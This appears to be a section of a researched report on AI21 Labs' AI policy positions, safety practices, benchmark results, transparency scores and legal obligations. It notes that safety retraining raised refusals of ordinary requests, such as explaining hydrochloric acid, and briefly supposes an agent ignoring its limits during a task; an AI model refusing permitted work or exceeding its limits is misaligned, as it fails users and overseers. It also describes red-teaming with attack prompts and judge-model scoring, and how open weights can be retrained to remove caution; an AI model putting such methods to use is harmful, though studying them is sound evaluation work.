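Goshen's February 2025 essay, written after that year's World Economic Forum in Davos, is the closest thing to a policy statement by a founder. Goshen wanted to balance innovation with responsible governance, without stifling progress. He expected new regulations to shape the market in 2025. He contrasted the West, which he saw as emphasising regulation, transparency and ethics, with the East, which he saw as putting technological dominance and state control first. He wanted Israel to engage closely with policymakers abroad.

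Almost anyone in the industry could agree with this, because Goshen did not say which rules would stifle progress or which risks justified some delay. He was more specific about business, writing that regulation, privacy and security concerns were limiting the use of cloud services in fields such as telecommunications and energy, and that companies there were turning to AI they could run on their own machines. AI21 sold such models, so strict data rules could bring it customers. This may help explain why Goshen wrote about governance without hostility, though he did not make that connection himself.

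AI21 also has a Chief AI Policy Officer, Shanen Boettcher, a former Microsoft product manager. AI21's *Shanen Boettcher appointed Chief AI Policy Officer* describes his job as overseeing the responsible use of AI at the company. The website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a profile, *Shanen Boettcher*, that gives his focus as reliable and trustworthy products for businesses. Neither description mentions work on legislation.

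Boettcher probably wrote *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, an AI21 article on the OECD's blog, which the OECD's page *AI Risk & Accountability* appears to date to 19 December 2024. The article is written in the first person by a member of the OECD's expert group on risk and accountability, and the blog lists Boettcher as a contributor. The article compares a language model to an employee, who should follow a code of conduct. AI21 wrote such a code by turning the OECD's broad principles into 60 specific instructions, and customers can add rules for their own industry or adjust the model's safeguards when regulation changes.

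This is a method for following rules and takes no position on what the law should require. AI21's *AI Code of Conduct* goes a little further and claims that a company shows accountability mainly through transparency and engagement with customers, regulators and independent third parties. By that definition, a company could be accountable even if no one had the power to penalise it. AI21 applied the same OECD principles to its own risks in its April 2025 report to the organisation (AI21, 2025).

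### Particular laws

AI21 and its founders seem to have taken no detailed public position on the EU AI Act, any US bill or any Israeli law. Shoham said the imitation of voices and faces kept him awake at night, but he did not propose a law against it in either interview.

At an early 2024 panel covered in Calcalist's *Nvidia Sr. Director of AI Research*, Noa Elefant Loffler, who took part as Google's head of government affairs, and Meir Levin, Israel's deputy attorney general, supported separate rules for each sector. Shoham did not address that question. When the moderator asked how to make the wider use of AI safe, Shoham recommended more precise, specialised small models, which AI21 was then developing.

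Sector rules would fit his belief that the harm from an error depends on how the AI is used, since a health regulator could demand more accuracy than an art school would. Because he doubts the extinction risk, he would probably have little enthusiasm for laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Both points are inferences from his views on risk, and his opinions about legislation may be quite different.

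### Shoham's advice to the Israeli state

Shoham has been much more specific about what governments should pay for. Since June 2023 he has headed the scientific advisory committee of Israel's National Program for Artificial Intelligence. In 2025 the programme had an approved budget of one billion shekels through 2027. By then, Israel's State Comptroller had found that the country had no AI strategy and no supercomputer. Shoham told Globes that the programme needed ten times as much, but that it was not his place to set national priorities.

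He was most concerned about a shortage of researchers. By his count, fewer than 100 researchers at Israeli academic institutions worked on core AI, about as many as at Stanford alone, and Israel needed at least twice that number. He did not think Israel could compete with the United States, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates in buying processors. He thought it should concentrate on algorithms, where it was strong, and offer that expertise to foreign organisations in exchange for access to computing power.

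Shashua has likewise argued that Israel must invest in AI infrastructure to compete, according to a Globes headline. He and Shoham both ran companies that stood to gain from such spending, and Shoham was advising the state while AI21 was building language models in Israel. On the 2024 panel, Gal Chechik of Nvidia also called for more public investment, but Nvidia sells the processors that some of the money would buy. The shortage of researchers is a better argument for the larger budget, because it doesn't depend on which companies would benefit.

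Shoham's model was France, where President Macron had made AI a priority, funded it and promoted it abroad. He concluded that professionals should lead the work "without bureaucratic constraints, and no politics". The Israeli prime minister's office was planning a new AI authority at the time, and he was talking about how to run a national research programme, not about exempting AI companies from regulation.

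## AI21's published safety practices and the rules that applied to it

Few laws required AI21 to test its language models or report on them, so most public evidence about its safety work comes from documents it chose to publish. The broadest of these is AI21 Labs' *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It follows the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire the OECD runs for the G7 on how AI developers manage risk. AI21 belonged to an OECD task force that helped develop the framework.

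AI21 bases both the report and its code of conduct on the view that accountability comes mainly from transparency and engagement with outsiders. This view is reasonable because a bank that buys a language model has little way of knowing how the model will behave, and a small developer cannot foresee every failure. If the developer publishes its rules, tests and results, the bank can judge whether the model suits its purpose, and outsiders can point out mistakes. But this works only if the published material is detailed enough for others to check.

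### The 60 tenets

AI21's code of conduct has 60 instructions, which the company calls tenets. Each is a short rule about what a model should refuse to write, and together they cover four of the OECD's five principles for AI. The fifth, accountability, applies to the company itself. The published list, in AI21 Labs' *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI*, has 59 tenets: 20 on growth and well-being, 15 on human values and fairness, nine on transparency, and 15 on security and safety. The sixtieth, on support for illegal activity, appears only in the results.

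One tenet requires the model to refuse to write anything suggesting "that humans should not be in control". Others cover everyday business risks, such as a chatbot posing as a lawyer or doctor. Some are very broad. For example, a model that refused to write anything "accusatory or judgmental" could not draft a complaint to a supplier.

AI21 used the tenets for red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. According to *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, researchers at the safety-testing company Haize Labs wrote 1,000 attack prompts for each tenet, or 60,000 in all. (The Hiroshima report gives the number as "thousands" per tenet.) A second language model rated each of Jamba's responses from 1 (no violation) to 10 (extreme violation). AI21 used the compliant responses as good examples in the next round of training and the others, after human review, as bad examples.

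In one test, a prompt asked the model to claim that human knowledge was outdated compared with its own. Jamba did so and scored 10. Another prompt, in mock-Elizabethan English, asked how humans could hope to match an AI. Jamba agreed that it processed data faster but listed several things it could not do, and scored 5.

AI21 aimed for an average of 6 or below after training, and 5 or below after it then added a system message, a standing instruction that accompanies every request.

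| Model | After training (target 6.000) | With system message (target 5.000) |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Large | 5.906 | 5.062 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 5.449 | 5.070 |

Both models met the first target and narrowly missed the second. *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise* gives a more favorable account, saying that testing continued until no response scored above 5. That cannot be true of the models in the table, because an average above 5 requires at least one score above 5.

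The averages also don't show how often the attacks worked. An average of 5.06 could mean that 45% of the attacks succeeded completely, if every response scored either 1 or 10, or that none did, if every response scored about 5. A business would need to know which was closer to the truth, especially for the most serious tenets. The better scores also depend on customers using the system message, which AI21 offers as an example but doesn't require.

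### Benchmarks and outside testers

AI21 also used public benchmarks. *Jamba-1.5* reports results on RealToxicity, which measures how offensive a model's text is, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On RealToxicity, where lower is better, the large model scored 6.7 and the small one 8.1, close to the 8.2 scored by Google's Gemma 2 9B. On TruthfulQA, where higher is better, the large model scored 58.3, between Llama 3.1 70B at 60.7 and Mistral Large 2 at 50.4. The small model scored 54.1, slightly higher than its two competitors. Jamba was therefore about as safe as similar models on these two tests, but neither test covers dangerous requests.

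Enkrypt AI, which tests models and sells safety training for them, did include such requests in its tests. *Jamba 1.5a* (Boettcher, 2025) reports Enkrypt's results for the small Jamba model and several competitors. Lower scores are better. The model Jamba 1.5a is a version of Jamba that Enkrypt retrained to refuse more harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests | Chemical, biological and nuclear | Toxicity | Insecure code |
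|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.67 | 14 | 13.64 | 78.67 |
| Jamba 1.5a | 14.44 | 10.33 | 2.73 | 49.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.44 | 8 | 2 | 24.44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.78 | 7.33 | 0.55 | 46.67 |
| Mistral Small | 60.56 | 11.83 | 5.45 | 79.11 |
| Cohere's Aya 23 8B | 58.89 | 9.17 | 13.36 | 80.44 |

The original Jamba had the worst score of the six in the first three categories. AI21 had released that model's weights in August 2024, eight months before it published this comparison. The company deserves credit for publishing results that made its own model look bad.

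Enkrypt retrained the model to favor acceptable answers over unacceptable ones, using pairs of examples. The model moved from 80th to 11th place on Enkrypt's safety ranking of more than 125 models, and its general abilities barely changed. However, its refusals on a test of difficult user requests rose from 3% to 10.2%, and it would no longer explain how to make hydrochloric acid.

Boettcher wrote that the new version beat Claude 3 Haiku for safe business use. The new version ranked higher overall, but Haiku did better in all four categories above and worse only on a fifth, bias. Enkrypt had also designed the training, run the tests and compiled the ranking, so it was evaluating its own work. AI21 described its dealings with Enkrypt and Haize Labs as paid consulting, but did not disclose who controlled the release of the two firms' findings.

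### AI21 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

AI21 cites its scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence of its accountability. The index, a Stanford-led project, rates developers on how much they disclose about their models. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each, covering how a developer built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it.

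For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) searched for public information on ten developers and scored AI21 well below the average. It got no points on the 32 indicators about data, labour and computing power. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers to submit reports, and AI21's score rose by 50 points, to 75. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its score fell to 66, but it ranked third of 13 developers, behind IBM and Writer, another company that sells AI to businesses.

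| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all developers | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

In the Hiroshima report, AI21 claimed "a top score" in the latest index. That was fair, since it had come second of 14 in 2024 and had announced its exact rank at the time. AI21 later came first among the six companies that the index had scored every year (Stanford University, 2025).

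The fall from 75 to 66 is hard to interpret because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter. But AI21 did become less open about the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, which it disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025.

A high score does not mean that a model is safe, because AI21 could earn points by disclosing that it lacked protections. Its score tripled between 2023 and 2024, although the researchers scored the same model, Jurassic-2, both times. In the 2024 edition, AI21 earned a point for stating in its report, *AI21 Labs: Jurassic-2*, that it had not filtered harmful material out of the training data. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, for the 2025 edition, gives it points for admitting that it had no rewards for finding flaws, no formal procedure for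 reporting them, no promise not to sue well-meaning researchers and no whistleblower policy. These admissions are useful to a customer, but they don't show that a model is reliable, so AI21 was wrong to write in its 2024 announcement that the score "underscores the reliability" of its models.

AI21 lost points on several indicators that would let an outsider check its safety claims. It told Stanford that its testers had published all their prompts, but the researchers found too little in the documents to repeat the tests. They found before-and-after safety results only for the predecessor of Jamba 1.6, the model under review. AI21 gave no figures on how often it enforced its usage rules, although the principles it published with OpenAI and Cohere in 2022 had called on developers to share what they learned about misuse.

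AI21 was more open than the frontier developers, probably for commercial reasons. The three highest-ranked companies in 2025 all sold mainly to businesses, and AI21 said in 2024 that its customers had been asking for more transparency. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

### Omissions from the Hiroshima report

AI21 was less forthcoming with the OECD than with Stanford. In the Hiroshima report, it reused the same text to answer several questions. It gave one paragraph, about tenets and attack prompts, as its answer on bias in training data and on research into environmental risks and benefits, although attack prompts are unrelated to a model's energy use. It used another paragraph, about publishing research and talking to competitors, to answer five questions, with small additions. One of the five was whether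 AI21 reports incidents publicly. AI21 told Stanford directly that it does not.

The report names three benchmarks but gives no test results, so a reader cannot tell how well any of the practices worked. AI21 told the OECD that it did not reward people for reporting flaws because it hired outside experts instead. Hired experts examine what the company pays them to examine, but Jamba was free to download, so many other people could have looked for flaws too. A small reward might have encouraged them to report what they found. AI21 did provide an email address for such reports and promised to acknowledge them within 72 hours.

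The report does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system. But AI21 told Stanford that it tested for seven risks, including such weapons, and Enkrypt's scores also cover these weapons. Two of the tenets are about AI seeking power or escaping human control, but they apply only to what a model writes. An agent that refuses to praise rule by machines could still ignore its limits while carrying out a task, and none of AI21's published tests measured whether agents do this.

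### Small models and open weights

AI21 could reply that it had less reason than a frontier developer to test for catastrophes. According to Wan and colleagues, several companies had reported by 2025 that they needed safeguards to reduce their models' biological risks to an acceptable level. Those models were much more capable than Jamba. Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone could also download, matched or beat Jamba on most general tests. Someone looking for help with a weapon would have gained little from choosing Jamba, so its release probably added very little to the danger.

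Open weights weaken this defence, because AI21 could not withdraw a model once people had downloaded it, or make them install the system message. Enkrypt retrained Jamba using only the public weights, and someone else could use the same method to make the model less cautious. Testing before release is therefore more important. Enkrypt, a small outside company, was able to run such tests, so cost was not much of an obstacle. AI21 should have published test results on dangerous requests when it released the weights, though it did not need a frontier developer's safety programme.

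The reply is also less relevant to AI21's current business, because Maestro can run agents on other companies' models, including some far more capable than Jamba. The small size of AI21's own models therefore no longer limits what its software can do.

### Voluntary commitments

In July and September 2023, two groups of companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on managing the risks of AI. Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 list of 14 developers marks eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and IBM, as participants in either round. AI21, Mistral and Writer are not among the eight.

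AI21 does not appear to have joined the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which developers promised to set limits on the risks they would accept from their most capable models. When Stanford asked for a complete list of its commitments to government bodies, AI21 named only the OECD's principles and framework. It also does not appear to have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which opened for signature in summer 2025.

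There is no sign that AI21 refused to join any of these. Governments aimed the first two mainly at large or frontier developers and may never have invited AI21. The Hiroshima report shows that AI21 was willing to take part in a voluntary scheme, though that scheme involved describing its practices rather than meeting a standard.

### Legal thresholds

The main laws on advanced AI place the heaviest duties on developers based on computing power or revenue. AI21's last published figure for computing power is the 6 × 10²³ calculations used to train Jurassic-2.

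| Rule | Threshold | AI21 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ calculations, in the EU's guidelines | Jurassic-2 was six times above it |
| EU AI Act, model with systemic risk | 10²⁵ calculations | Jurassic-2 used about 1/17 of this |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, frontier model | 10²⁶ calculations | Jurassic-2 used about 1/170 of this |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, main duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Below $50 million |

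AI21 did not publish the figure for Jamba, but its hardware gives a rough upper limit. It told Stanford that it had trained Jamba on about 1,500 processors, 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. Suppose that all the Nvidia processors were H100s, the fastest kind it listed, and that every processor ran at 40% of its rated speed. Together they would have performed about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second:

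10²⁵ ÷ (4.2 × 10¹⁷ per second) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about nine months

AI21 last updated the training data for Jamba-1.5 in March 2024 and released it that August, so the model almost certainly stayed below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The same processors would have needed more than seven years to reach the American threshold.

AI21 therefore fell outside the main duties of the two state laws on both computing power and revenue. The RAISE Act also takes effect only in January 2027, and AI21 stopped selling models in May 2026. The EU AI Act did apply to AI21, because it had customers in the EU and its larger models were above the lower threshold. The Act requires developers of such models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for models under a free and open licence. These duties have applied to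 new models since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring older ones into line, more than a year after AI21's sales ended.

It is unclear whether AI21 still uses the tenets. They were rules for Jamba's answers, but Maestro's customers can choose other developers' models, which have their own rules. AI21 also no longer sells a flagship model that could be scored in the Transparency Index, the outside measure it cited most often as proof of its accountability.
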